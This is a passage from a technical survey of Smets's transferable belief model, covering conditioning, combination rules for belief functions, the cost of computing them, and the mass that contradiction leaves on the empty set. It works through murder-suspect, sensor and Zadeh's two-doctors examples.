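Smets shows that the two situations differ by adding that soldier 2 had decided not to choose post 3 if soldier 1 chose post 1. This excludes the third set of notes. If post 2 is inaccessible, only the first set remains, and you are certain that the guard is at post 1. If you only saw that post 2 was empty, soldier 2 could still be at post 3 under the sixth set, so your belief in post 1 stays at 2/3.

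A probabilist might consider all the sets of notes equally likely, which gives 18 equally probable combinations of notes and selected soldier before you look. If post 2 is empty, 13 combinations remain, and 11 of those put the guard at post 1, so the probability that the guard is there is 11/13, or about 0.85. The probability that each soldier was selected also changes, to 3/13 for soldier 1, 4/13 for soldier 2 and 6/13 for soldier 3.

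Levi had this effect in mind in 1983 when he asked why news about the answers should leave the probabilities behind them unchanged. Soldier 3 would certainly have left post 2 empty, and the others might not have, so finding it empty makes soldier 3 more likely. Smets replies that no probability exists on the combinations of notes and soldiers, so it does not matter that three combinations remain for soldier 1 and four for soldier 2.

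Smets's reply is a valid objection to the particular numbers, because equal chances for the six sets of notes are as arbitrary as the even split between Peter and Paul, but it does not remove the problem. Let u and v be the probabilities that soldier 1 and soldier 2 would have gone to post 2. After you see that post 2 is empty, soldier 3 has a probability of 1/(3 − u − v). This is at least 1/3, and equals 1/3 only if neither of the others would ever have gone to post 2. Conditioning the whole family gives post 1 a probability between 1/2 and 1, so on that approach even the belief of 2/3 is too high.

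In Smets's model, soldier 1 loses mass only if the news would be impossible with him on duty. An empty post 2 is fully plausible with any of the three soldiers on duty, so none of them loses mass. The model does not distinguish news that was certain to come from news that only might have come.

### News about one case and news about a class

Smets's broken circuit example tests the same point. You start with a belief of 0.4 that the circuit came from factory A, which makes green circuits, and 0.6 that it came from factory B, which makes white or pink ones. After a sensor reports "not pink", both beliefs stay the same in the model, while a Bayesian who had split B's 0.6 evenly between white and pink raises the probability of A to 0.57.

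Smets contrasts the sensor's report with news that none of B's circuits in this equipment was pink. He calls a change of belief a *generic revision* when the news is about a whole class, and a *factual revision* when it is about a single case. He considers the generic case uncontroversial. The Bayesian had divided the 0.6 between white and pink on the assumption that B's circuits came in two colours. That assumption was wrong, so the Bayesian goes back to 0.4 and 0.6 and puts all of the 0.6 on white.

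Smets concludes that both kinds of news should leave you with 0.4 for green and 0.6 for white. After either kind of news, the broken circuit is white if and only if it comes from B.

The argument has a gap. If "from B" and "white" have become equivalent, you must believe them equally from now on, but it does not follow that your belief in B is the same as it was before the news. Smets supplies that step separately, by judging that the sensor's report is irrelevant to the factory, and a Bayesian denies this step.

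Voorbraak takes the distinction between news about one case and news about a class from Dubois and Prade, and assigns a different operation to each. He represents your opinion as a family of probabilities. After news about one case, you condition every member. After news about the general set-up, you keep only the members consistent with it, which he calls *constraining*. In the Mr Jones case, an undercover agent might report that Big Boss had decided to use Paul if the coin chose a man. Only the probability that gives Paul 0.5 and Mary 0.5 is consistent with this report, so Mary stays at 0.5, as in Smets's model. Peter's alibi is news about one case, so you condition on it.

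Voorbraak's argument for treating the alibi this way depends on a second report. After learning of the alibi, you read that Big Boss would have tossed another fair coin to decide between Peter and Paul. This report is about the chances before the murder. If you apply it to the family you have already conditioned, Peter and Paul must be equally likely. Peter's probability is now 0, so Paul's must be 0 too, and Mary is certainly the killer, which is absurd. If you had instead constrained the family with the alibi, the report would contradict it. The correct order is to add the second coin to the original family and then condition on the alibi, which gives Mary a probability of 2/3.

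This argument doesn't damage Smets's model, because the order of the reports doesn't matter there. The second coin is a separate piece of evidence, with a mass of 0.5 on {Peter, Mary} (if a man did it, it was Peter) and 0.5 on {Paul, Mary}. After the alibi, the masses are 0.5 on Paul and 0.5 on Mary. Combining the two by multiplying masses and intersecting sets gives 0.5 on Mary, 0.25 on Paul and 0.25 on the empty set, and after normalisation Mary has 2/3. The result is the same if you learn of the coin before the alibi.

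But the calculation creates a new problem for the model. If the report had described a biased coin that picks Peter with probability t, Mary's probability would have been 1/(2 − t). Before you read the report, you know that any such report will raise your betting probability for Mary or, if t = 0, leave it unchanged, yet you keep it at 0.5. Smets's model remains consistent because he rejected the sandwich principle, which forbids this pattern. For a reader who expects such reports to matter, this problem is the best reason to prefer the range from 0.5 to 1.

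The range also has a drawback, which is that learning a relevant fact has made your opinion less precise. Before the alibi, you knew that Mary's probability was exactly 0.5, and afterwards you know only that it is at least 0.5.

### Belief as probability and belief as evidence

Halpern and Fagin's *Two Views of Belief* (1992) attributes many of the problems with belief functions to a confusion between two uses. The first treats a belief function as a generalised probability, such as the lower limit of a family of probabilities, and revises it by conditioning the family. The second treats it as a representation of evidence, which turns one opinion into another, and combines it with other evidence by Dempster's rule. Dubois and Prade (2013), in *Updating with Belief Functions, Ordinal Conditioning Functions and Possibility Measures*, a 1990 conference paper, make a slightly different distinction.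 They contrast Fagin and Halpern's use of belief functions to capture imprecise probabilities with Smets's use of them to measure certainty, and note that opponents often forget that certainty need not refer to an unknown probability.

Smets's model does not fit neatly into either of Halpern and Fagin's descriptions. The 0.5 on {Peter, Paul} comes from the chance of a coin, which they would count as partial knowledge of a probability. Smets treats it as support for a statement and conditions it as they would condition evidence. They can therefore accuse him of mixing two theories, as he accused others, but this objection is convincing only if you accept that the coin's known chance must be part of some larger probability.

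The results can differ widely, as in the three prisoners problem. In *A New Approach to Updating Beliefs* (2013, also a 1990 conference paper), Fagin and Halpern condition the family of probabilities and find that the prisoner's chance ranges from 0 to 1/2, which covers every possible habit of the guard. Dempster's conditioning gives 1/2, which they call "much more mysterious".

The same family also explains the 1/2. The probability of the news can't be greater than pl(B), and it reaches that limit only in the members in which all of each mass that overlaps B falls inside B. Conditioning only those members gives Dempster's conditioning with normalisation. For the prisoners, these are the members in which the guard gives the name he actually gave whenever he has a choice. For Mr Jones, they are the ones with t = 0, and for the soldiers, the ones in which nobody would have gone to post 2.

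If you think an unknown probability underlies your masses, using Dempster's conditioning amounts to assuming that what you learned had the highest probability your masses allow. That is sometimes reasonable, but not always. Smets avoids this assumption only because he denies that the family of probabilities compatible with the masses describes anything.

When no mass lies wholly outside B, the probability functions in the family that give B the highest probability all give it probability 1. Dempster's conditioning then gives the same result as Voorbraak's constraining. Someone who interprets belief as a family of probability functions can therefore accept Smets's numbers as the right response to a general fact but reject them as the response to an alibi.

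*Updating Sets of Probabilities*, a 1998 paper by Grove and Halpern (2009), also describes constraining as one of several ways to update a family. Its postulates lead instead to conditioning every member. One postulate is that revising a whole family gives the same result as revising each member and collecting the results. Another is that learning B and then C gives the same result as learning both at once. Constraining satisfies both of these, so ruling it out takes further postulates.

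### Later proposals

In *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions*, Kerkvliet and Meester (2015) build a calculus for legal evidence that keeps Dempster's conditioning but not his rule of combination. They call the conditioning very natural and note that the combination rule has attracted much criticism. Their companion paper, *Quantifying knowledge with a new calculus for belief functions* (2015), gives a simple case in which one of two people, A or B, has committed a crime. You learn that the criminal has a DNA characteristic that occurs in the population with probability p, and that A has it too.

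Suppose you have no prior opinion about guilt. With probability p², both people have the characteristic, and both remain suspects. With probability p(1 − p), only A has it, and A must be guilty. In the remaining cases A lacks it, which the news rules out. After normalisation, Dempster's conditioning gives a belief of 1 − p that A is guilty and leaves p uncommitted. If p is 0.01, the belief is 0.99. A Bayesian who thought the two equally likely to be guilty gets 1/(1 + p), which is also about 0.99.

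The belief function gives 0.99 without a prior, which is attractive in court, where nobody wants to defend one. But if other evidence had given A only one chance in a hundred, Bayes' theorem would give about 0.5, and conditioning over all possible priors gives the range from 0 to 1. The 0.99 is the probability that B lacks the characteristic, and the calculation leaves it unchanged when you learn that the criminal has the characteristic. Someone who thinks B is probably guilty would lower it. Levi's objection therefore applies to this calculus too.

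Other proposals deal with uncertain news, such as a report from a police officer who is only fairly sure that the man at the station was Peter. For probabilities, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule is to condition once on the news and once on its denial, then average the results, weighted by how probable the news and its denial now seem. Smets extended the rule to belief functions in *Jeffrey's rule of conditioning generalized to belief functions* (2013), a paper from 1993.

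The most direct response to the Mr Jones problem is to restore a prior probability over the answers. Zhou and Feng do this in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, keeping two sets of masses. One set measures what the evidence contributes and follows Dempster's rules. The other also includes the prior and guides decisions. When some answers are ruled out, each group's mass in the second set is multiplied by the share of the group's prior probability held by its remaining answers. If the prior is split evenly between the men, Paul has half the prior probability of {Peter, Paul}, so the alibi reduces the mass of 0.5 to 0.25. After rescaling, Mary has 2/3. If the guard is equally likely to give either name when he has a choice, the same formula gives the prisoner 1/3 instead of 1/2.

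These are the Bayesian answers, but Zhou and Feng get them by requiring a probability that Smets designed his model to do without. Their extension suits someone who has a prior and wants to keep a separate record of the evidence. If you don't know how Big Boss would have chosen between Peter and Paul, the extension doesn't solve the problem, because you still have to choose a prior.

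## Combining separate pieces of evidence

In the case of Ann, Ben and Carl, the witness, the blond hair and the informer each have their own basic belief assignment. You can't merge them by conditioning, because none of them rules out a suspect for certain. The transferable belief model uses the *conjunctive rule* instead. You multiply each mass in one assignment by each mass in the other and put the product on the answers that the two sets share:

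m₁₂(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summed over all pairs B, C whose intersection is A.

For the witness and the hair there are four products.

| | Hair: 0.6 on {Ann, Carl} | Hair: 0.4 on Ω |
|---|---|---|
| Witness: 0.7 on {Ben, Carl} | {Carl} 0.42 | {Ben, Carl} 0.28 |
| Witness: 0.3 on Ω | {Ann, Carl} 0.18 | Ω 0.12 |

Your belief that Carl did it is now 0.42, although neither piece of evidence supported him in particular. He is the only blond man. His plausibility stays at 1, because he belongs to all four sets. Ben's plausibility is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40 and Ann's is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. (The informer names Ann, which contradicts the witness, so adding him would leave some mass on the empty set.)

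### Multiplying commonalities

The *commonality* q(A) is the total mass on the sets that contain A. It has no everyday meaning, but it makes the conjunctive rule simple. An intersection contains A exactly when both of the original sets do, so

q₁₂(A) = q₁(A) × q₂(A).

The commonality of {Ann, Ben} is 0.3 under the witness's assignment and 0.4 under the hair's. Their product, 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, is the mass on Ω in the table. A single suspect's commonality equals their plausibility, so Ben's plausibility of 0.40 is 1 × 0.4. Plausibilities of larger sets don't multiply. For example, "Ann or Ben" has a plausibility of 1 under each assignment but 0.58 after combination.

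You can combine evidence in any order, because the order of factors doesn't matter in a product. This includes evidence that clears a suspect, since Dempster's conditioning is the same as combining with an assignment that puts all its mass on the remaining answers. Suppose Ben has an alibi. If you clear him before combining, the witness's masses become 0.7 on {Carl} and 0.3 on {Ann, Carl}. All of the hair's mass is then on {Ann, Carl}, so combining it with the witness's evidence leaves those masses unchanged. If you combine first and then clear Ben, the 0.42 and 0.28 end up on {Carl} and the 0.18 and 0.12 on {Ann, Carl}, which gives the same result.

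You can also remove evidence. If the hair turns out to belong to a police officer, you divide each combined commonality by the hair's and get the witness's assignment back. The evidence you remove must have left some mass on the whole frame, since otherwise you would divide by zero, and it must have been part of the combination. If you try to remove the informer from a combination that never included him, Carl's commonality becomes 1/0.5 = 2, which no assignment can have.

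### Three derivations of the rule

Dempster multiplied masses because they were probabilities of independent circumstances. Smets's model assumes no underlying probability, so he needed another justification. Smets (1990) gave axioms that lead to the rule for two distinct pieces of evidence. Pichon and Denœux (2010), in *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination*, point out that this derivation and several similar ones rest essentially on requiring that the result not depend on the order in which the evidence is combined or on how it is grouped. They add that these derivations yield the rule without normalisation, even where the result is loosely called Dempster's rule.

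In Klawonn and Smets's model, evidence can move the mass on a set only to smaller sets inside it. They call such a change a *specialisation* and describe it by a matrix whose entries give the share of the mass on each set A that ends up on each subset B of A, including A itself. The shares for each A add up to one. Dempster's conditioning on a set C is the least committed specialisation that leaves no plausibility outside C.

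They then require that adding a new piece of evidence and conditioning give the same result in either order. This determines the whole matrix. For example, if you start from total ignorance, the hair evidence moves 0.6 from Ω to {Ann, Carl} and leaves 0.4 on Ω. Someone who knows only that Ann is innocent has all their mass on {Ben, Carl}. If they had heard about the hair first, they would have had 0.6 on {Ann, Carl} and 0.4 on Ω, and clearing Ann would have turned this into 0.6 on {Carl} and 0.4 on {Ben, Carl}. Since the order must not matter, the hair evidence has to move 0.6 of any mass on {Ben, Carl} to {Carl}. The same argument works for the other sets.

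| Where the mass is now | Share that moves because of the hair | Share that stays |
|---|---|---|
| Ω | 0.6 to {Ann, Carl} | 0.4 |
| {Ben, Carl} | 0.6 to {Carl} | 0.4 |
| {Ann, Ben} | 0.6 to {Ann} | 0.4 |
| {Ann, Carl}, {Ann} or {Carl} | none | 1 |
| {Ben} | 0.6 to the empty set | 0.4 |

If you apply this to the witness's 0.7 on {Ben, Carl} and 0.3 on Ω, you get the four masses of the conjunctive rule.

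The proof is short and uses no probability, but its premises are strong. One is that evidence only narrows beliefs down. Klawonn and Smets limit the result to cases where you add evidence without withdrawing any, so it doesn't cover the news that the witness was drunk. The shares in the table also have to be the same whatever you believed before, even if your earlier belief came partly from the same hair. Anyone who thinks that Peter's alibi in the Mr Jones case should raise the probability that Mary did it will not be persuaded, because the argument uses Dempster's conditioning at every step.

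Pichon and Denœux instead use the principle of least commitment. They call w the *weight* of an assignment that puts 1 − w on one set and w on the whole frame. The witness's assignment has w = 0.3. Shafer's weight of evidence is −log w, so a small w means strong evidence. When two such assignments support the same set, the conjunctive rule multiplies their weights. Smets showed in 1995 that you can describe any assignment with some mass on the frame by a list of weights, one for each smaller set, and the conjunctive rule multiplies these lists set by set.

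Pichon and Denœux consider every rule that combines weights separately for each set and leaves an opinion unchanged when it is combined with vacuous belief. They prove that if such a rule always gives a genuine assignment, it can never produce a weight larger than the product of the weights being combined. Larger weights mean less commitment, so the conjunctive rule, which multiplies the weights, is the least committed rule of this kind. They admit that the set-by-set requirement is harder to interpret than the one about vacuous belief, but argue that each weight represents an elementary piece of evidence about one proposition, so it makes sense to combine weights for the same proposition.

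The theorem depends on allowing weights greater than 1. For example, suppose an assignment on {a, b, c} has masses of 0.3 on {a, b}, 0.5 on {b, c} and 0.2 on the frame. Combining separate pieces of evidence for {a, b} and {b, c} would also put some mass on their overlap, {b}, but this assignment puts none there. A weight of 7/4 on {b} corrects for this. Smets interpreted this weight as a "debt of belief", a reason not to believe b.

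When no weight exceeds 1, you can take the smaller of two weights instead of multiplying them. Like multiplication, this leaves an opinion unchanged when you combine it with vacuous belief, but it commits you to less. For two witnesses with a weight of 0.3 each, it gives 0.3 and multiplication gives 0.09. Most assignments in practice have no weights above 1, so for ordinary testimony the principle of least commitment favours the smaller weight. Multiplying requires the further judgement that the pieces of evidence are distinct.

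### What counts as distinct

Combining the witness's assignment with itself raises the mass on {Ben, Carl} from 0.70 to 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. This is right if a second, equally reliable person also saw a man, but wrong if a clerk filed the same statement twice. Combining ten copies would raise your belief that a man did it to 0.99999. The masses are the same in both situations, so you can't tell from them whether you are counting one witness twice.

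When a probability underlies the masses, you can define independence by a product of probabilities, though it may still be hard to check whether the condition holds. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* notes that the independence assumption became "even more problematic" when Shafer dropped the probability space.

In a 1984 conference paper, Smets proposed a definition of distinctness and a rule for evidence that isn't distinct. He also lists another definition from 1992. In his 2000 survey, he still finds distinctness ill-defined. He says that, mathematically, it means the two separate opinions are enough to determine the joint one, and he suggests that "non-interactive" may be a better name. A combination rule needs this condition, but the definition doesn't help you find out whether this witness and this hair meet it.

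Klawonn and Smets define distinctness more concretely. A new piece of evidence is distinct from what you already have if no informative piece of evidence follows from both. This rules out the clerk's error, because everything in the second copy is also in the first. Taken literally, though, it also means that two witnesses who agree are never distinct. Suppose two strangers both testify that the killer is a man. The statement "at least one of these two testimonies is true" follows from either of them, and it also supports a male killer. You could exclude artificial statements of this kind, but then you would need to say which pieces of evidence are natural.

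Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, complains that users of the transferable belief model usually leave independence undescribed and "just intuitively assumed". He works through some cases:

- Two military experts who watch an aircraft from the same hotel terrace hold highly dependent beliefs. If one of them watches a radar screen several kilometres away instead, you can treat their beliefs as independent.
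- A physician takes two X-rays in one session in case the first is blurred. The pictures contain the same information, whereas an X-ray and a laboratory test give separate arguments for a diagnosis.
- Three people want to know the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910. One has the forecast from the day before, one has a postcard, and one has a newspaper photograph. If all three sources point to sunshine, the resulting beliefs may be numerically equal, but they are still independent.

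Daniel included the weather example because an anonymous reviewer had rejected one of his analyses, arguing that two equal belief functions must be the same information.

He also makes the doubtful claim that several sensors measuring the same property of a product always give fully dependent beliefs, even if none of them influences another, because they repeat a single piece of evidence. Dempster's view that such measurements are often independent seems right. If each sensor fails for its own reasons, agreement between two of them makes it less likely that either has failed. Two X-rays are different, because whatever hides a fracture in the first will probably hide it in the second.

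A practical test is therefore to ask whether one cause could make both sources wrong. Users of the model can ask this informally, but the question concerns how failures occur together, which is what a joint probability describes. Daniel advises anyone who assumes independence without defining it to justify the assumption as well as state it.

### When the sources overlap or one may be wrong

People often receive opinions that others have already combined. In an example from Smets's survey, one colleague combines the testimony of the first and second of three witnesses, and another combines that of the second and third. If you combine your colleagues' opinions, you count the second witness twice. Suppose each witness says "a man" with a reliability of 0.7. The correct belief in "a man" is 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, but you get 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.992. If you know what the second witness said, you can divide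 one copy of that testimony out. Correcting the result is harder when you know that your colleagues shared some evidence but not which.

Smets proposed considering all the opinions that could be reached from each colleague's opinion by adding evidence, and choosing the least committed. In 2000 he reported solutions for special cases and said that a general one, based on the information content of a belief function, would appear later. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions Induced by Non Distinct Bodies of Evidence* (Denœux, 2007) presents a rule for overlapping evidence, developed from ideas that Smets had suggested to Denœux. This *cautious rule* takes the smaller of the two weights for each set. Combining an opinion with itself therefore leaves it unchanged, so a duplicate statement is not counted twice.

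For the three witnesses, each colleague has a weight of 0.09 on {Ben, Carl}, and the cautious rule keeps 0.09, which gives a belief of 0.91, below the correct 0.973. The rule correctly counts the second witness once, but it also treats the first and third as if they might be the same person.

The cautious rule has other limits:

- It protects you only when the overlapping sources support exactly the same set. The witness has a weight on {Ben, Carl} and the hair has one on {Ann, Carl}, so there is nothing to compare, and the cautious rule gives the same 0.42 for Carl as the conjunctive rule. It would do so even if the witness had handed in the hair himself, and one dishonest man stood behind both pieces of evidence.
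- It can turn ignorance into belief. Take the assignment above with a weight of 7/4 on {b}, in which the belief in b is 0. If you combine it with vacuous belief, the rule replaces 7/4 by 1, and the belief in b jumps to 0.43. Denœux accepts this as the price of a rule that is easy to calculate, and argues that weights above 1 are rare.
- Like the method of dividing evidence out, it needs assignments with some mass on the frame. This matters little, because you can always discount an opinion by a tiny amount.

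Pichon and Denœux show that no rule that combines weights set by set can leave an opinion unchanged both when you combine it with vacuous belief and when you combine it with itself. If vacuous belief has no effect, the combined weight can't exceed the product of the two weights, so combining a weight z below 1 with itself gives at most z², which is less than z. You therefore have to choose between the conjunctive rule and a rule that is safe against duplicates, and you can decide only from what you know about the sources.

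Both rules assume that you accept both assignments as they stand, with your doubts about the sources already in the masses. Sometimes you can only say that at least one source is right. The *disjunctive rule* multiplies masses as before but puts each product on the union of the two sets:

m(A) = Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), summed over all pairs B, C whose union is A.

For the hair and the informer, the union of {Ann, Carl} and {Ann} is {Ann, Carl}, which gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the other 0.70 goes to the whole frame. If neither assignment has mass on the empty set, beliefs multiply under this rule, so the result is never stronger than either source alone. The rule is useless for the witness and the hair, because "a man or a blond" covers all three suspects. You can conclude more if you know that exactly one of two plain statements is true. If exactly one of "a man" and "a blond" is true, the killer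 is either Ben, a man who isn't blond, or Ann, a blond who isn't a man.

The same method works for any number of sources and any such statement about which of them are right. Smets says this was long known, for example from a 1986 paper by Dubois and Prade. He added a family of weighted mixtures of these rules but admitted their practical meaning was still unclear. All of these rules multiply masses, so the sources must still be distinct. For sources that overlap and may also be unreliable, Denœux gives the bold rule, which is the cautious rule's counterpart for unions.

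### The cost of working with sets

A frame with n answers has 2ⁿ subsets, and an assignment may put mass on all of them. If you combine two such assignments directly, you multiply every mass in one by every mass in the other, which takes 4ⁿ multiplications. That is about a million for ten answers and about a trillion for twenty.

Commonalities reduce this to one multiplication per subset, but you then have to convert masses into commonalities and back. The *fast Möbius transform*, which Smets worked on with Robert Kennes around 1990, does both conversions one answer at a time. For each answer, you take every set that lacks it and add to its value the current value of the same set with that answer included. The table shows this calculation for the combined masses of the witness and the hair.

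| Set | Mass | After Ann | After Ben | After Carl (commonality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty set | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {Ann} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| {Ben} | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| {Carl} | 0.42 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| {Ann, Ben} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| {Ann, Carl} | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| {Ben, Carl} | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ω | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the step for Ben, for instance, {Carl} has 0.60 and gains the 0.40 on {Ben, Carl}. Converting commonalities back to masses works the same way, with subtraction instead of addition. Each conversion takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ additions or subtractions, about ten million for twenty possible answers. With two conversions at the start and one at the end, the whole combination takes about 33 million operations instead of a trillion.

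The number of subsets still doubles with each new answer, so thirty answers require storing more than a billion numbers. *Theory of Evidence*, a draft report on software for belief functions, gives the complexity of these computations as #P, a class of counting problems with no known efficient general method.

In many applications, combining evidence takes little computation because the frame is small or only a few sets carry mass. Combining the evidence from the witness and the hair took four multiplications. The classifier for three forms of a disease had 500 patient records, but its frame has only eight subsets, so combining all the records takes about 4,000 multiplications of commonalities. In 1999 Smets thought the amount of computation was a real problem but manageable, as long as people avoided brute force and used approximations for large problems. He also said that nobody had studied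 the question seriously.

### Sensors that know different answers

The conjunctive rule needs both assignments to be on the same frame. Smets describes a case from the work of F. Janez in which they are not. One sensor was trained to distinguish airplanes from helicopters, and another to distinguish helicopters from rockets. Nobody knows how the first would react to a rocket or the second to an airplane. Both observe the same object. The first sensor gives 0.6 to "airplane", 0.1 to "helicopter" and 0.3 to "airplane or helicopter". The second gives 0.7 to "helicopter", 0.2 to "rocket" and 0.1 to "helicopter or rocket".

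Only helicopters are familiar to both. Smets requires that if you restrict both opinions to helicopters and combine them, you get the same result as when you combine them first and restrict afterwards. Restricted in this way, the first sensor has 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 on "helicopter" and the second has 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8. Their combination puts 0.32 on "helicopter" and 0.68 on the empty set. Smets then spreads these two masses over the full frame. Let H be the set {helicopter}. For a set S of answers, let S₁, S₂ and S₀ be the parts of S inside the first sensor's frame, the second sensor's frame and H. Then

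m(S) = m₀(S₀) × m₁(S₁)/m₁(S₀ | H) × m₂(S₂)/m₂(S₀ | H),

where m₀ is the combination of the restricted opinions. The 0.32 spreads over the four sets that include helicopters. All of the 0.68 goes to "airplane or rocket".

The pignistic probabilities are 0.455 for an airplane, 0.355 for a rocket and 0.19 for a helicopter. Smets finds this sensible. The first sensor should have recognised a helicopter, so the object is probably an airplane, which the second sensor reports as a helicopter because it has never been exposed to airplanes. A probabilist would have to reconstruct each sensor's probabilities for all three objects from its probabilities for two, and infinitely many reconstructions fit.

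However, the model's own principles suggest another answer. The least committed way to extend an opinion to a larger frame is to add the missing answer to each of the opinion's sets, as with the detective who assumed that Ann was innocent. The first sensor's 0.6 then goes on "airplane or rocket", and the second sensor's 0.7 goes on "airplane or helicopter". Both opinions are now on the same frame, so you can apply the conjunctive rule.

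| Set | Smets's formula | Missing answers added, then the conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0 | 0.42 |
| helicopter | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| rocket | 0 | 0.02 |
| airplane or helicopter | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| airplane or rocket | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| helicopter or rocket | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| all three | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| *pignistic probability of an airplane* | 0.455 | 0.655 |

Both columns meet Smets's requirement about helicopters and differ only in how they divide the 0.68. His argument for an airplane fits the right-hand column better. A helicopter is unlikely because the first sensor would have recognised it, and by the same reasoning a rocket is unlikely because the second sensor would have recognised it. Smets's formula uses only the first point, which is why it leaves so much mass on "airplane or rocket".

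## Reading the mass that contradiction leaves on the empty set

In the case of Ann, Ben and Carl, you have combined the evidence from the witness and the hair, and still have to add the informer's assignment, 0.5 on {Ann} and 0.5 on Ω. When you add it, half of each earlier mass stays on its set and the other half moves to that set's intersection with {Ann}. Two of the sets, {Ann, Carl} and Ω, contain Ann, so {Ann} gets 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15. The other two don't, so 0.21 + 0.14 = 0.35 goes to the empty set.

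| Set | Before the informer | After the informer | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| {Ann} | 0 | 0.15 | 0.231 |
| {Carl} | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.323 |
| {Ben, Carl} | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.215 |
| {Ann, Carl} | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.138 |
| Ω | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.092 |
| empty set | 0 | 0.35 | removed |

Normalisation divides the remaining masses by 0.65, which keeps their proportions and loses only the 0.35 on the empty set. A colleague who sees just the right-hand column can't tell it from the opinion of a single, uncontradicted source.

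*The Nature of the Unnormalized Beliefs Encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013; originally a 1992 conference paper) gives two arguments against sharing out the lost mass. Smets makes them about conditioning, but they also apply here. One is that plausibility is the most support a set could receive, so new evidence should never raise it. Ann's plausibility was 0.30 before the informer spoke and stays at 0.30 afterwards without normalisation, but normalisation raises it to 0.46. Smets admits that a critic can question this argument, because it depends on his own definition of plausibility.

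His other argument is the homomorphism requirement from his axioms, which Bayesian conditioning violates in the broken circuit example because it rescales. If you mix the opinions "certainly green" and "white or pink, evenly" with weights 0.4 and 0.6 as before, but rule out pink without rescaling, you get 0.4 for green, 0.3 for white and 0.3 on the empty set, whether you mix or rule out pink first.

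If you then normalise, green gets 0.57, as it does for the Bayesian. So the requirement is a reason not to normalise early, but it doesn't count against normalising at the end, as Dempster recommends.

### Zadeh's two doctors

Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory, made the problem famous in his 1984 review of Shafer's book. In his example, two doctors examine a patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour.

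| | Concussion 0.99 | Tumour 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis 0.99 | empty set 0.9801 | empty set 0.0099 |
| Tumour 0.01 | empty set 0.0099 | tumour 0.0001 |

The conjunctive rule leaves 0.0001 on the tumour and 0.9999 on the empty set. Dempster's rule divides the 0.0001 by itself, which gives the tumour a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

The certainty does follow from the doctors' opinions if you take them literally. Each gives the other's diagnosis no chance, so if both are right, only the tumour remains. A Bayesian who multiplies the two distributions gets the same answer. *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions* (Dubois and Prade, 1985) showed that under Dempster's rule a zero and a very small value can lead to very different results. Suppose each doctor moves 0.001 from the tumour to the other's diagnosis. After normalisation, the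 mass on the tumour drops from 1 to 0.04, and meningitis and concussion get 0.48 each.

No sensible person would keep trusting both doctors completely. The normalised result hides their conflict, whereas the transferable belief model shows it as a mass of 0.9999 on the empty set. That is all the model adds, because the pignistic probability also divides by 1 − m(∅). An agent who ignored the empty-set mass would still bet on the tumour as a certainty. Martin (2019), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, criticises Smets's approach for hiding the conflict at the decision step.

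### Was the model a reply to Zadeh?

The dates only partly support the common account that Smets devised the model in response to Zadeh's example. Smets's thesis, which included a Bayes' theorem for belief functions, came six years before Zadeh's review. In a footnote to the 1992 paper, Smets recalls that he gave up normalisation in 1980, during a conversation with Zadeh and Ronald Yager in Acapulco, because of counterexamples like Zadeh's.

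Zadeh's objection therefore explains one feature of the model, the mass on the empty set, but Smets's stated aims were broader. According to its abstract, his 1990 paper on combination describes a way to quantify belief, examines how open and closed worlds affect conditioning, and offers axioms that justify Dempster's rule. The main paper, by Smets and Kennes, presents a two-level model of belief.

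### A missing answer or a disagreement

Smets gives two explanations of a positive m(∅). Under the open-world assumption, the true answer may be missing from the frame. Otherwise, the mass measures the conflict between the pieces of evidence.

Both explanations fit the first murder case when Phil and Tom both have alibis and the 0.7 for "a man" ends on the empty set. The killer may be a man nobody listed, or the witness may have been wrong. Normalising makes Mary certainly guilty, which would be a serious mistake if you had forgotten a suspect. *A Protocol for Selecting a Rule of Combination*, by El-Mahassni, gives the same warning about cyber attacks, where sensors that recognise only a fixed library of attacks may misidentify a new one.

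In 1992 Smets tried to unify the two explanations. When you list the answers you can think of, you implicitly condition your beliefs on that list. Any belief you would have given to the unlisted answers then moves to the empty set, just as mass does after an alibi. On this account, m(∅) always measures contradiction, whether between two sources or between your evidence and your list.

Both kinds of mass can end up on the empty set, and you can't tell them apart from the total alone. You can often find out which kind you have by extending the list of possibilities. In the first murder case, if you add "another man" and "another woman" and put the witness's 0.7 on {Phil, Tom, another man}, the alibis move the 0.7 to "another man" and leave nothing on the empty set, so the original mass there came from a list that was too short.

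In the case of Ann, Ben and Carl, adding strangers to the list leaves the conflict at 0.35. That figure is the witness's 0.7 for "a man" times the informer's 0.5 for Ann, and no stranger can make both of them right. In general, you add the unlisted answers to every set whose source allows for them and combine the masses again. Any mass that leaves the empty set was there because the list was incomplete, and the rest is due to disagreement between the sources.

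Two works from 2025 separate contradiction from missing answers within the calculation. In *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, Skau, Bowers and colleagues (2025) let a source put mass on "anything except these answers", which includes answers nobody has listed. They give missing answers a set of their own but keep m(∅) = 0, so contradiction has to be normalised away.

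They rework Zadeh's example as a weather forecast with rain, snow and hail on the list. Alice is sure that it won't hail and gives 0.9 to no snow either. Bob is sure that it won't rain and also gives 0.9 to no snow. Combining their beliefs puts 0.99 on "none of the three", which might mean sleet, and 0.01 on "neither rain nor hail".

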